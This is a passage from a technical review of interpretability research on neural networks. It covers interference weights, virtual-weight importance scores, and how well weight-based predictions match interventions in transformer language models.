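In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) replicated the harder model but left the matrix that compresses the features untrained, because only this version reliably gave the same pattern. They then learned a ranking of the virtual weights by repeatedly removing the lowest-ranked ones, in varying numbers, and adjusting the ranking to keep the loss low. This ranking identified the real weights far better than weight size did. Keeping only the highest-ranked weights could give a lower loss than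 keeping all of them, so the interference weights were harmful as a group. Testing weights one at a time can't show this, because the effect of deleting several together isn't the sum of their individual effects.

### A small language model, weight by weight

Toy models show that interference weights can exist, but their designers chose the features and the task. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer trained on English text and computer code. The model has four attention heads, a 256-dimensional residual stream and 2.9 million parameters. It has no normalisation, so every linear path through it is a fixed product of matrices.

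The researchers replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features, plus a correction for the transcoder's errors. They then multiplied out every path between the inputs (4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions), the features and the 4,096 logits. This gave about 331 million virtual weights in six families:

| Family | What each weight connects | Number (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens → Logits | The current token or position to a possible next token | 21 |
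| Features → Logits | A transcoder feature to a possible next token | 17 |
| Tokens → OV → Logits | An attended token or position to a possible next token, for each head | 84 |
| Tokens → Features | The current token or position to a feature | 21 |
| Tokens → OV → Features | An attended token or position to a feature, for each head | 84 |
| QK | A query token or position to a key token or position, for each head | 105 |

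The expanded model computes exactly the same outputs as the original but has more than 100 times as many weights. All of these weights come from products that pass through the 256-dimensional residual stream or a 64-dimensional head, so training couldn't set them independently.

Turner, Wu and Batson measured two properties of each weight. Effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's predictions:

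$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Var}_p(a)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[a^T F a\big], \qquad F = \text{diag}(p) - pp^T$$

Here $p$ contains the model's probabilities for the next token, $a$ contains the weight's contribution to each logit, and the average is over text. The variance is zero if the weight adds the same amount to every logit, which is right because such a change doesn't affect the softmax's output. The formula estimates how much the predictions with and without the weight differ, measured by KL divergence in nats.

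For a weight $w$ that leads directly to the logit of token $j$, the formula reduces to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\big]$$

where $s$ is the activation of the source. A large weight therefore has little effect if its target is implausible whenever its source is active. Suppose that $s$ is 1. A weight of 4 to a token with probability 0.0001 scores about 0.0008, while a weight of 1 to a token with probability 0.3 scores about 0.1. The smaller weight is over 100 times as effective.

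Helpfulness is the average increase in the loss when one removes the weight. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. For weights that lead directly to a logit, there is an exact formula:

$$\text{helpfulness}(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + s w\,\mathbf{1}_{j=t}\big]$$

The last term counts only when $j$ is the correct token $t$. If $w$ is positive, the logarithm is negative or zero, because raising the score of token $j$ lowers the probability of every other token. A positive weight can therefore help only if its target token is sometimes correct.

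The main example comes from the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which the model splits into several tokens, ending in "IN" and "E". The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the logits is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. By the formula, this weight can only have made the model worse. The harm was small because other paths lowered the score of "utions" so much that the weight's effectiveness was about a thousand times below that of the most effective weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead of size put "T" first and "E" second, and the other top weights also went to plausible upper-case endings.

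Badly chosen features can't explain the strange weight in this example, because tokens and logits are known from the start and don't depend on a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder. The virtual weight is large only because of compression. Training would have lowered it if training could have adjusted it separately.

Large virtual weights weren't always misleading, however. One feature responded to Chinese text. Its largest positive weights led to the Chinese full stop and the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and its most negative weights led to Latin-alphabet tokens. These large weights were helpful, and sorting by effectiveness hardly changed the list. Another feature responded mainly to the ends of French words, but its largest weights led to Arabic script. Sorting by effectiveness moved the Arabic tokens down the list, although some harmful weights remained among the most effective.

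Two strong connections can also nearly cancel each other. Position information reached one feature, which was active on newlines in computer code, along two paths, one direct and one through attention. As the input from one path went up by 1, the input from the other went down by about 0.99. Together they supplied at most about 30% of the input needed to activate the feature, even though its largest positive inputs came from positions, which suggested that it detected where in the text a token was.

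The feature depended on attention to earlier pieces of code, such as "public". Newlines and other whitespace tokens received similar amounts of input through attention, but the direct weights from the other whitespace tokens were strongly negative, so those tokens needed much more attention input to activate the feature. The direct weight from the newline token was weakly positive and ranked far down the list. Someone looking for the largest positive weights would therefore have missed the explanation that the feature ignored the other whitespace tokens. Ranking by effectiveness put the newline and whitespace weights at the top.

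### How much of the model is interference?

Turner, Wu and Batson also removed weights from the whole expanded model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The trained model's loss was 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for guessing every token with equal probability.

| Weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

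Removing 70% of the virtual weights reduced the model's improvement over random guessing by only about 0.2%, and removing 85% reduced it by about 1.4%. Removing the smallest weights first hurt performance much more. Most virtual weights therefore have almost no effect on ordinary text, and a weight's size is a poor guide to whether it has an effect.

The remaining model is still far from readable. Removing 85% of the weights leaves about 50 million, which is 17 times the number of parameters in the original transformer. Removing 99% brought the count down to roughly that of the original but badly damaged the model's predictions.

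The results for helpfulness were similar. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. At that rate, the expanded model would have over 150 million helpful weights. Many of these may be accidental rather than learned, because accidental weights would help slightly about as often as they hurt slightly, and roughly 40% of the sample was harmful. But the total benefit from helpful weights was about 13 times the total harm from harmful ones, and most of it came from a small share of the weights. Just 2.4% of the sampled weights accounted for 90% of the benefit, and 13.6% accounted for 99%.

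The most effective weights were almost all helpful. In each of the six families, the most effective helpful weight was at least 10 times as effective as any harmful one. At moderate effectiveness, harmful weights were mixed with helpful ones, so no cutoff could remove all the harmful weights without also removing some helpful ones.

Turner, Wu and Batson conclude that virtual weights are not inherently misleading, because they describe real parts of the computation, but that a large weight isn't guaranteed to be helpful or even effective. The Chinese feature supports the first conclusion and "utions" supports the second. The weights alone don't show which case applies. Both measures of importance require running the model on a lot of text, and helpfulness takes too much computation to measure for every weight, even in this tiny model. Olah and colleagues tried scores that take less computation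 and combine weights with data on which features are active together.

The researchers doubt that a better score would make the model much more readable, since so many weights seem to contribute. They suspect that the features are the problem, because the same computation can need many weights in one set of features and few in another. For example, grouping tokens by language or part of speech might replace thousands of small weights with one. Their own transcoder had several polysemantic features.

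The percentages may not hold for larger models. This model has a single layer, and its loss was still falling when training stopped. Deeper models have longer paths, more features per dimension and normalisation, all of which could change the proportion of interference.

### Overlap between related features

Several studies use "interference" for any overlap between feature directions, including overlap that helps the model. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference, which comes from having too few dimensions, from structural interference, in which features share dimensions because they are related. In its example, a model may store the days of the week in a shared subspace so that Monday lies between Sunday and Tuesday.

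*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that overlap can improve accuracy when features are correlated. If two features usually occur together, each is evidence for the other. Giving them similar directions adds to each feature's signal roughly what the other feature would predict, so the overlap strengthens the signal and the model doesn't need to filter it out. A virtual weight that comes from this overlap is helpful, so it isn't an interference weight under the loss-based definition. The angle between two directions isn't enough to determine whether their overlap helps.

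*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) therefore measures what it calls effective interference, which combines the overlap between features with how the features are used. This measure distinguishes overlap that adds to a feature's signal from overlap that reduces it, and frequent weak interactions from rare strong ones. In the paper's experiments, sparse autoencoders with constrained designs selectively reduced overlap between features that were active together. Features that don't occur together can keep a large overlap, as in the toy model with two sets of features.

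Correlations also make comparing two seeds a weaker test for interference, because the test assumes that different networks arrange their features independently. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, checked this assumption with small networks that had to identify the strongest of several classes. The arrangement of the classes varied widely between seeds when the inputs were uncorrelated, but was almost identical when there were strong correlations across all the classes.

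The same agreement appears in image classifiers, where each class has a direction in the last layer. Among five networks trained from different seeds on each of four datasets, the overlaps between class directions had correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 across seeds, and similar classes such as cats and dogs had similar directions. Agreement between two models is therefore not enough to show that a weight is real, but disagreement is better evidence that a weight isn't needed, since the second model works without it.

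### Can interference weights be ignored?

Effectiveness and helpfulness are averages over a particular set of inputs. A weight that has almost no effect on ordinary text can still matter on an unusual input, so removing it may do harm. In the pentagon, the weight of −1.171 had no effect until features 1 and 3 were on together.

Someone could deliberately construct such inputs. An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often invisible to a person, that makes a network give a wrong answer. Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition might help explain adversarial examples. Without superposition, changing output $i$ of the copying network requires changing input $i$. With superposition, an attacker can also make small changes to many unrelated inputs, and the interference weights add them up.

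An input change of length $\epsilon$ can change the preactivation of output $i$ by up to $\epsilon$ times the length of row $i$ of $U$. Without superposition, that length is 1. With 100 features spread as evenly as possible over 20 dimensions, it is $\sqrt{100/20}$, or about 2.2, and 80% of its square comes from interference weights. Elhage and colleagues found experimentally that vulnerability to attack more than tripled as superposition formed.

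*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested the link between superposition and vulnerability to attack in both directions, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Making features rarer increased superposition, and the networks generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training, in which the network also learns from attacked inputs, reduced superposition. In one pair of networks, the average interference was twice as high in the one without this training.

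Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, explains that adversarial training makes these networks store fewer features. In one test, 30 of the 100 features were strong and 70 were weak. Ordinary training kept all 100 when features were rare enough, but adversarial training always dropped exactly the 70 weak ones. So in this toy model, the network became more robust by losing information, not by storing the same features with less interference.

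The evidence from larger networks is less direct, because nobody can yet change superposition itself in such a network and see whether its vulnerability to attack changes. Gorton and Lewis compared versions of the image classifier ResNet18 that had received different amounts of adversarial training. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately, which suggests less superposition. In the last stage of the network, a strong attack also raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351.

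Stevinson and colleagues controlled superposition more closely by forcing image classifiers to represent their classes in a few dimensions. For each successful attack, they used the overlaps between class representations to predict which other classes the attack would make more or less likely. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 with 10 classes in 2 dimensions, but only 0.16 with 10 dimensions. In a classifier without this restriction, trained with a light penalty on large weights, the correlation was 0.14, and it rose as the penalty grew stronger. Interference therefore explains some attacks well and others hardly at all, and the researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable but not necessary.

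In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) looked for pairs of language-model features with unrelated meanings but overlapping directions. When they pushed a small model's activations along one feature's direction, the model's predictions shifted towards words associated with the other feature, and the shift tended to be larger when the directions overlapped more. Some of these pairs occurred in more than one model, and some interventions based on them also affected larger models, which is a reason not to dismiss all such overlap as random noise. However, the researchers pushed the activations artificially, so their results don't show how often the same effects occur on ordinary text.

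Olah and colleagues think researchers can probably ignore interference weights when studying what a model has learned to do, which is their priority for AI alignment. They aren't fully convinced, and they suggest that whether a global account of a network is possible may depend mainly on whether these weights can be ignored.

Turner, Wu and Batson's pruning results support ignoring most virtual weights when describing average behaviour on text like the training data. They don't show that one feature can never activate another, because the test text included no inputs chosen to make the effects of many interference weights add up. To rule out an effect on every input, researchers have to count those weights too, including ones that look useless on all the text tested so far.

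## How well do weights alone predict the effects of interventions?

Because of interference, some strong connections in a network have no effect, but only tests can show how often predictions from the weights are wrong. Several research teams have read connections off the weights of trained language models, then checked them by intervening or by comparing them with circuits, which are sets of components that earlier interventions had shown to carry out a task together. Such predictions can produce false alarms, which are strong connections that turn out to have no effect, and misses, which are effects that the weights did not predict. Most of the studies measured only one of these kinds of error.

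### Links between attention heads

Two attention heads in different layers are connected only through what one writes to the residual stream and the other reads from it. Elhage and colleagues measured how well the two match with the composition score:

$$C = \frac{\lVert W_2 W_1 \rVert_F}{\lVert W_2 \rVert_F\,\lVert W_1 \rVert_F}$$

Here $W_1$ is the earlier head's OV matrix, $W_2$ is one of the later head's matrices, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score measures value composition if $W_2$ is the later head's OV matrix, key composition if it is the QK matrix, and query composition if it is the transpose of the QK matrix. In value composition, the earlier head changes what the later head copies, while in key and query composition it changes where the later head attends.

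The score lies between 0 and 1. Wang (2026) proved in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* that randomly rotating one of the two heads' directions gives an average squared score of exactly $1/d$, where $d$ is the dimension of the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, $d = 768$, so chance would produce a score of about $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$.

Elhage and colleagues found high key-composition scores between previous-token heads and induction heads in a two-layer transformer without MLPs. Previous-token heads copy information about each token to the next position. Induction heads use this information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it.

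The score worked much less well in a larger model, GPT-2 small. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) tested it on a known circuit that completes sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Duplicate-token heads respond to the repeated "John", and inhibition heads pass this signal to mover heads, which copy names to the output. The mover heads then attend less to "John". The researchers found that pairs of heads known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random pairs.

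They got clearer results by splitting each matrix into parts. The singular value decomposition writes a head's matrix as a sum,

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{64} s_i\, u_i v_i^T$$

in which each component reads one direction and writes one direction. A link that uses only one component is easily lost in the score for the whole matrix. Suppose that two heads each spread their weight evenly over 64 directions, share exactly one of them, and are otherwise randomly oriented. The score for the full matrices is then about 0.039, barely above chance, but the score for the shared component of the earlier head is 0.125.

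The known links stood out when each component had its own score. For example, one component of inhibition head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6) had a score with mover head 9.9 that was five standard deviations above the average for that head's components.

Merullo and colleagues then tested these components by deleting them from the weights. They measured how much more attention the mover head gave to the right name than to the wrong one. Deleting the highest-scoring component of a single inhibition head generally lowered this difference by 7–14%, but had little effect in head 7.3. In another test, they kept only one component in each inhibition head. Keeping the highest-scoring components left a difference of about 0.3, compared with 0.7 in the intact model. Keeping the components with the largest singular values left only 0.04, so the largest components were not the ones that mattered for this link.

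The decomposition worked for query composition, between inhibition and mover heads, and for value composition, between duplicate-token and inhibition heads. It didn't work for key composition, where no component of the previous-token head 4.11 stood out in its link to the induction head 5.5.

This link may use many directions at once instead of one or two. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, compare the entire subspace that one head writes to with the subspace that another reads from:

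$$\text{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i$$

The $\theta_i$ are the angles between the two subspaces. The measure ignores how strongly each head uses each direction. In GPT-2 small, it gave high scores to links from previous-token heads, including 4.11, to induction heads. But 4.11 also scored highly with many other heads, so its high scores aren't strong evidence for any particular link.

The two measures often disagree about which links are strongest. Yamagiwa and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89 between the measures over all pairs of heads. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, which a researcher would investigate first, the correlations fell to between −0.25 and 0.19.

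Tests that start from known links can reveal only the links a score misses, so researchers have to start from high scores to find false positives. Merullo and colleagues searched for unknown heads that might affect where mover head 9.9 attends, and the strongest candidate was a component of head 8.3. Deleting that component changed the attention difference in the names task by less than 0.01, so it was a false positive for that task.

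The component may still matter elsewhere, because head 8.3 tends to attend from a verb to a noun that fits it, such as from "eating" to "pork" but not from "drinking" to "pork". When Merullo and colleagues added a large multiple of the component's output direction to the residual stream, head 9.9 attended slightly more, on average, to the words that 8.3 attended to, but the results varied a lot from text to text.

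### Groups of heads

Wang scored every pair of heads in seven models and found that 70–89% of the pairs had scores far above or far below chance. A score far from chance therefore does little to narrow down the candidates.

Groups of heads gave a clearer result. Wang used the scores to sort heads into communities. One community contained all five known induction heads and two of the three mover heads from the names task, and ablating it removed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy from earlier text. Removing any group that contained all the induction heads would probably have done serious damage, since this kind of copying is their function. The ablation is therefore less informative than the grouping itself, which put these heads together using only the weights.

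Wang also combined the scores of all heads to find a two-dimensional subspace of the residual stream. Deleting it removed 82–96% of the induction ability of six models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. So we can use weights to locate a group of heads or a set of directions that matters for a behaviour. But neither test shows whether the score for a single pair of heads predicts how much one affects the other.

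### What a single head does to tokens

The weights of one head can also be used to predict which output tokens it promotes for each input token. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, introduced a method called MAPS, which computes

$$M_{st} = u_t^T\, W_O W_V\, x_s$$

where $x_s$ is the embedding of token $s$ and $u_t$ is the vector that converts the residual stream into the logit of token $t$. (In all but the largest of their six models, they first passed the embeddings through the first MLP.) If a head maps countries to capitals, the entry for "France" and "Paris" should be among the largest in the row for "France". Elhelo and Geva count a head as implementing a relation if this holds for at least 15% of a list of word pairs. For most relations, "among the largest" means the top 10 tokens, or the top 25 in Llama models.

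A threshold as low as 15% could produce false positives because related words have similar embeddings. To test this, Elhelo and Geva replaced the heads' matrices with random ones that had the same mean and standard deviation as the original matrices in the same layer. In five models, no random matrix passed the threshold. In GPT-2 xl, 5 of 1,200 random matrices passed, compared with 250 trained heads. Embeddings alone therefore explain very few of the classifications.

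The next test was whether the heads matter when the model answers questions. Elhelo and Geva removed up to 150 of the highest-scoring heads for each relation and compared this with removing the same number of other heads at random. They also measured accuracy on control tasks that used different relations. These are some of the results for Pythia 12B:

| Relation | Accuracy before | After removing random heads | After removing predicted heads | Control tasks, before and after removing predicted heads |
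|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 95% | 0% | 89% → 90% |
| Adjective to comparative | 91% | 82% | 20% | 92% → 63% |
| Country to language | 100% | 96% | 8% | 89% → 89% |
| Copying a word | 100% | 100% | 68% | 95% → 88% |

The drops were often smaller in the Llama models, but for 9 of 11 relations they were still larger than in both comparisons.

This is strong evidence that the predicted heads are important as a group. It is weaker evidence about individual heads, since a few important ones could account for most of the drop. The method also found 25 heads in GPT-2 small and 46 in GPT-2 medium that earlier circuit studies hadn't identified. Judging by their weights, these heads copy names or map countries to capitals. They may be active in other tasks, or some may be false positives.

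Some false alarms occur because $M$ leaves out the QK circuit. A head may be able to turn "France" into "Paris" but never attend to a country when the capital is needed. In Pythia 12B, the scores for name copying correlated at 0.86 with the heads' actual outputs when each head could attend only to the word itself. With normal attention, the correlation fell to 0.57. For countries and capitals, it fell only from 0.93 to 0.89.

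The method misses any operation that can't be expressed as a list of token pairs, such as one that depends on word order. It also finds little in early layers, possibly because those layers compute features that don't correspond to output tokens.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) matched learned features in neighbouring layers by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors, the directions that features add to the reconstruction. They removed the matched earlier feature in Gemma 2 2B to see whether the later one switched off. Removing the closest match worked much better than removing one chosen at random from the five closest, so cosine similarity contains information about influence.

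That comparison couldn't show how many strong effects the cosine misses. Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, addressed this by finding the effects first. They trained three sparse autoencoders on Pythia-160M, one on the residual stream before layer 8 ("state" features), one on the output of that layer's MLP ("update" features), and one on the residual stream after the layer ("target" features).

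Droste and colleagues ran 20 million tokens through the model and looked for triples in which a state feature and an update feature together predicted a target feature. Filtering out rare combinations left 262,735 triples. For each one, they removed the update feature's contribution from the MLP output wherever the state and update features were both active. They counted the effect as strong if the target feature changed by at least two of its standard deviations.

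The table sorts the triples by the cosine between the update and target features. The counts in the second row follow from the totals in the paper.

| Update–target cosine | Strong effect | No strong effect | Share with strong effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.7 | 2,254 | 957 | 70.2% |
| Below 0.7 | 35,871 | 223,653 | 13.8% |

A high cosine made a strong effect about five times as likely, and about 30% of the high-cosine triples had no strong effect. Strong effects without a high cosine were far more common, as only 6% of the 38,125 strong effects had a high update–target cosine. In 88.0% of strong effects, neither the update–target cosine nor the state–target cosine was high. With the threshold lowered to 0.4, both cosines still fell below it in 62.1% of strong effects.

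The false-alarm rate would probably be higher for someone who had only the weights. Droste and colleagues had already used activations to filter out triples whose features are rarely active together. Pairs of features that have similar directions but are never active on the same token would be false alarms, but they aren't in the table.

The miss rate, on the other hand, may say more about the cosine than about weights in general. Removing an update feature $u$ with activation $z_u$ subtracts $z_u d_u$ from the residual stream. By the formula for a sparse autoencoder, this changes the target feature's preactivation by

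$$-z_u\, (d_u \cdot e_t)$$

where $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. This is the virtual weight times an activation. The cosine compares $d_u$ with the target's decoder vector $d_t$ instead, and it ignores the lengths of vectors. An effect can therefore be strong despite a low cosine because $d_u$ matches $e_t$ better than $d_t$, or because $u$ is very active. Droste and colleagues didn't test the virtual weight, so their study doesn't show how many effects it would have missed.

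Even the virtual weight can't describe how the state feature affects the update feature, because that influence passes through the MLP's nonlinearity. In a smaller test, Droste and colleagues removed state features and found a strong effect on the update features in 3,765 of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs.

The cosine predicted effects better in Gemma-3-4B, though the check was partial. Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 triples that their activation-based score ranked highest, and found 12,139 strong effects. The update–target and state–target cosines were both below 0.7 for 53.6% of these, and both below 0.4 for 18.9%. Ranking triples by the update–target cosine would have put 68.2% of the strong effects in the top 30,000, compared with 13.8% for the state–target cosine. The lower figure is unsurprising because the test removed the update feature, not the state feature.

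### Features from transcoders

In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) used virtual weights in WeightLens, a method that describes transcoder features without a dataset. They assumed that a connection is meaningful only if it is much stronger than the other connections into the same feature, and that such connections tend to hold in every context.

The method first finds tokens whose embeddings match a feature's encoder vector unusually well. It then finds features in earlier layers with unusually large virtual weights into the feature and adds the tokens that describe them. Finally, it runs each candidate token through the model on its own and keeps it only if it activates the feature. Because of this last step, the final descriptions don't come from weights alone.

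At least one token passed this check for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. A feature that depends on context can fail the check even when all its strong connections are real, so these percentages aren't accuracy rates. Especially few features passed in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama.

One of the successes was a feature in layer 20 of Gemma that responds to the word "all". The virtual weights between features were informative here, since two of the feature's strongest connections from earlier features also appeared in an attribution graph for the text "The team completed all". But the direct weights from tokens were misleading. The tokens whose embeddings matched the feature best were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", and none of them activated it.

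Another false alarm was a strong connection from a feature for questions and FAQ pages to a layer 21 feature that responds to insects living on plants. The single-token check removed this connection.

The check can also reject connections that may be real. For example, a feature in layer 3 responds to Python code that draws plots, and an earlier feature that responds to words such as "plots" and "plotted" connects strongly to it. These words don't activate the later feature on their own, so WeightLens rejects the connection. Golimblevskaia and colleagues say that one can't tell from the weights whether the connection is meaningful.

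The descriptions were about as good as or better than those made from activations on two measures: whether a description is clear enough to use for writing new text that activates the feature, and whether the feature responds more to such text than to other text. They did worse on whether the feature responds only to what the description covers. None of these measures tests a particular connection between two features. Testing one would require overwriting the earlier feature and observing the later one, as Droste and colleagues did.

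### Problems with ablation as a test

A weight-based prediction can also seem wrong because of how researchers tested it. Ablation can understate influence when another component compensates for the one removed. For example, let

$$b = \text{ReLU}(1 - s), \qquad y = s + b$$

If $s$ is 1, then $b$ is 0 and $y$ is 1. Setting $s$ to 0 raises $b$ to 1, so $y$ stays at 1. The total effect of $s$ on $y$ is zero, even though its direct effect is 1. Someone who read the weight of 1 from $s$ to $y$ and then ablated $s$ would wrongly conclude that $s$ does not directly affect $y$.

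Laptev and colleagues found that removing one matched feature in Gemma 2 2B reduced the later feature's activation less when other matched features were also active. They also suggest that later layers of a language model can repair some of the damage from an intervention. Changing a single transcoder feature usually has little effect on a model's output, which Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute to redundancy.

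How much compensation by later components matters depends on where researchers measure the effect. Droste and colleagues measured the target feature immediately after the MLP whose output they had changed, so compensation cannot explain their false alarms. Merullo and colleagues removed components from layers 7 and 8 and measured attention in layer 9. When they deleted a component from head 7.3 and saw little change, inhibition heads in layer 8 could have compensated.

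The result of an ablation also depends on the value that replaces the removed part. The tests by Merullo et al., Elhelo et al. and Droste et al. all set the removed part to zero. Zero is a normal value for a sparse feature, since most features are inactive on most tokens, but an attention head's output is almost never zero. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) uses mean ablation instead, because it removes the variation between inputs while keeping each unit's average activation. The study repeats one evaluation with zeros to check whether this choice affects its conclusions.

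*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) repeats three objections to mean ablation that were raised in earlier work. Mean ablation can put the model into states that don't normally occur, its effects on measured performance can be unpredictable, and it removes variation that the model may rely on. Replacing an activation with its value on a second, similar text avoids some of these problems, but it can't detect a component that is essential to the task and has the same activation on both texts.

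The threshold for a strong effect may also be too low for features that are rarely active. If a feature has an activation of 1 on one token in 1,000 and 0 on the rest, its standard deviation over all tokens is about 0.03. With a threshold of two standard deviations, a change of only 0.06 in its activation would count as strong. If Droste and colleagues calculated standard deviations over all tokens, some of their 38,125 strong effects could be small compared with the feature's usual activation when active, and the cosine would have missed fewer important effects than the 88.0% suggests.

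Known circuits are an imperfect standard for similar reasons. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) notes that researchers can find different circuits in the same model depending on the kind of ablation, performance measure, data and estimation method. Several circuits can also describe the same behaviour accurately. A strong connection that is missing from a published circuit, such as the one from head 8.3 to head 9.9, may therefore be a false positive or a part of the model's computation that the original study missed.

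## What do activation data add to the weights?

A virtual weight can affect a computation only on inputs where its source feature is active, so the largest virtual weights may belong to connections that the model never uses. Data on which features are active together can filter these out. Researchers have used such data from many texts to rescale the virtual weights. They have also traced the connections on a single text, where they know every activation.

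### Weighting connections by coactivation

On any one token, a source feature $s$ contributes $z_s V_{st}$ to the preactivation of a later feature $t$ at the same position. Dunefsky and colleagues averaged this contribution over text, counting it only on tokens where $t$ is active. Ameisen and colleagues call the result the expected residual attribution (ERA):

$$\text{ERA}_{st} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(z_t > 0)\, z_s\big]\, V_{st}$$

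Weak activations are often polysemantic, so Ameisen and colleagues prefer a target-weighted version (TWERA), in which a token counts in proportion to the activation of $t$:

$$\text{TWERA}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_s z_t]}{\mathbb{E}[z_t]}\, V_{st}$$

The fraction is the average activation of $s$, weighted by that of $t$. Suppose $t$ has an activation of 2 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest, and four features have virtual weights into it:

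| Source | When it is active | Virtual weight | Weighted average activation | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never on the same token as $t$ | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | At strength 3, on half of the tokens where $t$ is active | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | At strength 8, on every token | 0.1 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | Never on the same token as $t$, because it switches $t$ off | −4 | 0 | 0 |

Source 1 has a weight of 5 but a score of zero because it contributes nothing while $t$ is active. ERA gives the same ranking here, but its scores are 100 times smaller because $t$ is active on only 1% of tokens. Neither score depends on the arbitrary scale of the source feature.

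Ameisen and colleagues tried TWERA on a feature that makes a small 18-layer language model say the name of a game. Many of the feature's largest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games. Ranking by TWERA removed many of these from the top connections and kept features related to games, such as another feature for saying a game's name and one for ultimate frisbee.

Ameisen and colleagues also checked how common unused connections are, using 1,000 features of the same model and about 150 million tokens. Most of the smallest weights, and a significant proportion of the largest positive weights (those beyond the 99.9999th percentile), connected features that were never active together. This suggests a lot of interference, but they acknowledge that it isn't proof, because the sample may have missed the tokens on which a connection matters.

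Sources 3 and 4 in the table illustrate two problems with TWERA that Ameisen and colleagues report. One is that many extremely small virtual weights get high scores, so the ranking depends heavily on coactivation and does more than remove large interference weights. Source 3 ranks first despite its weight of 0.1. It adds 0.8 to the preactivation of $t$ on every token, so it works like a bias and can't explain why $t$ is active on some tokens and not others. TWERA doesn't reflect this because it is calculated only from tokens where $t$ is active.

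The other problem is that these scores miss inhibition. Source 4 may have the strongest effect of the four, but it scores zero because it keeps $t$ inactive. In the extreme case of the network with four numbers, $t$ is always 0. ERA is therefore zero for both $a$ and $b$, and TWERA is zero divided by zero, even though ablating $b$ switches $t$ on.

TWERA also depends on the text used to measure coactivation, which Golimblevskaia and colleagues consider a limitation for a method based on weights. The effectiveness score in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* is a successor to ERA and TWERA that handles inhibition better but doesn't scale well to the largest models.

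### Restricting the inputs

Another option is to leave the weights unchanged and study fewer features. Ameisen and colleagues ran their models on 10,000 addition prompts, one for each pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. In the 18-layer model this left 2,931 features, and most of the virtual weights between them made sense. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 had positive weights to features for answers ending in 5.

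These intermediate features are necessary because one step can't detect a sum in general. If a feature takes both numbers as input, its preactivation adds one term for each number. Its preactivations for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore have the same total as its preactivations for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. A feature that is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5.

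Interventions on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku supported this account. On the prompt 36 + 59, the researchers replaced the activation of the features for a final 6 with its negative. This suppressed the later features for the last digit of the sum but left those for its approximate size mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. The exact answers are harder to interpret, because 98 would fit the model adding 9 to itself, but suppressing the features for a final 9 instead gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

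Addition is an unusually easy case because researchers can list every input and plot exactly when each feature is active. The restriction keeps a weight if each of its two features is active on at least one prompt, so some of the remaining weights may connect features that are never active on the same prompt. The result also doesn't show what these features do in other kinds of text.

### Attribution graphs

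On a single prompt there is no need to average, because every activation is known. Ameisen and colleagues build an attribution graph for a prompt in four steps:

1. Replace the MLPs with the features of a cross-layer transcoder.
2. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from what the MLP computed on this prompt, add the difference back as a constant.
3. Freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators at their values on this prompt.
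4. Draw a node for each token, active feature, error constant and likely next token, and an edge for each direct attribution.

Adding the constants and freezing attention and normalisation makes the output match the original model's exactly on the chosen prompt. Without the constants, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model led to the same top prediction as the original model on only half of a set of test prompts.

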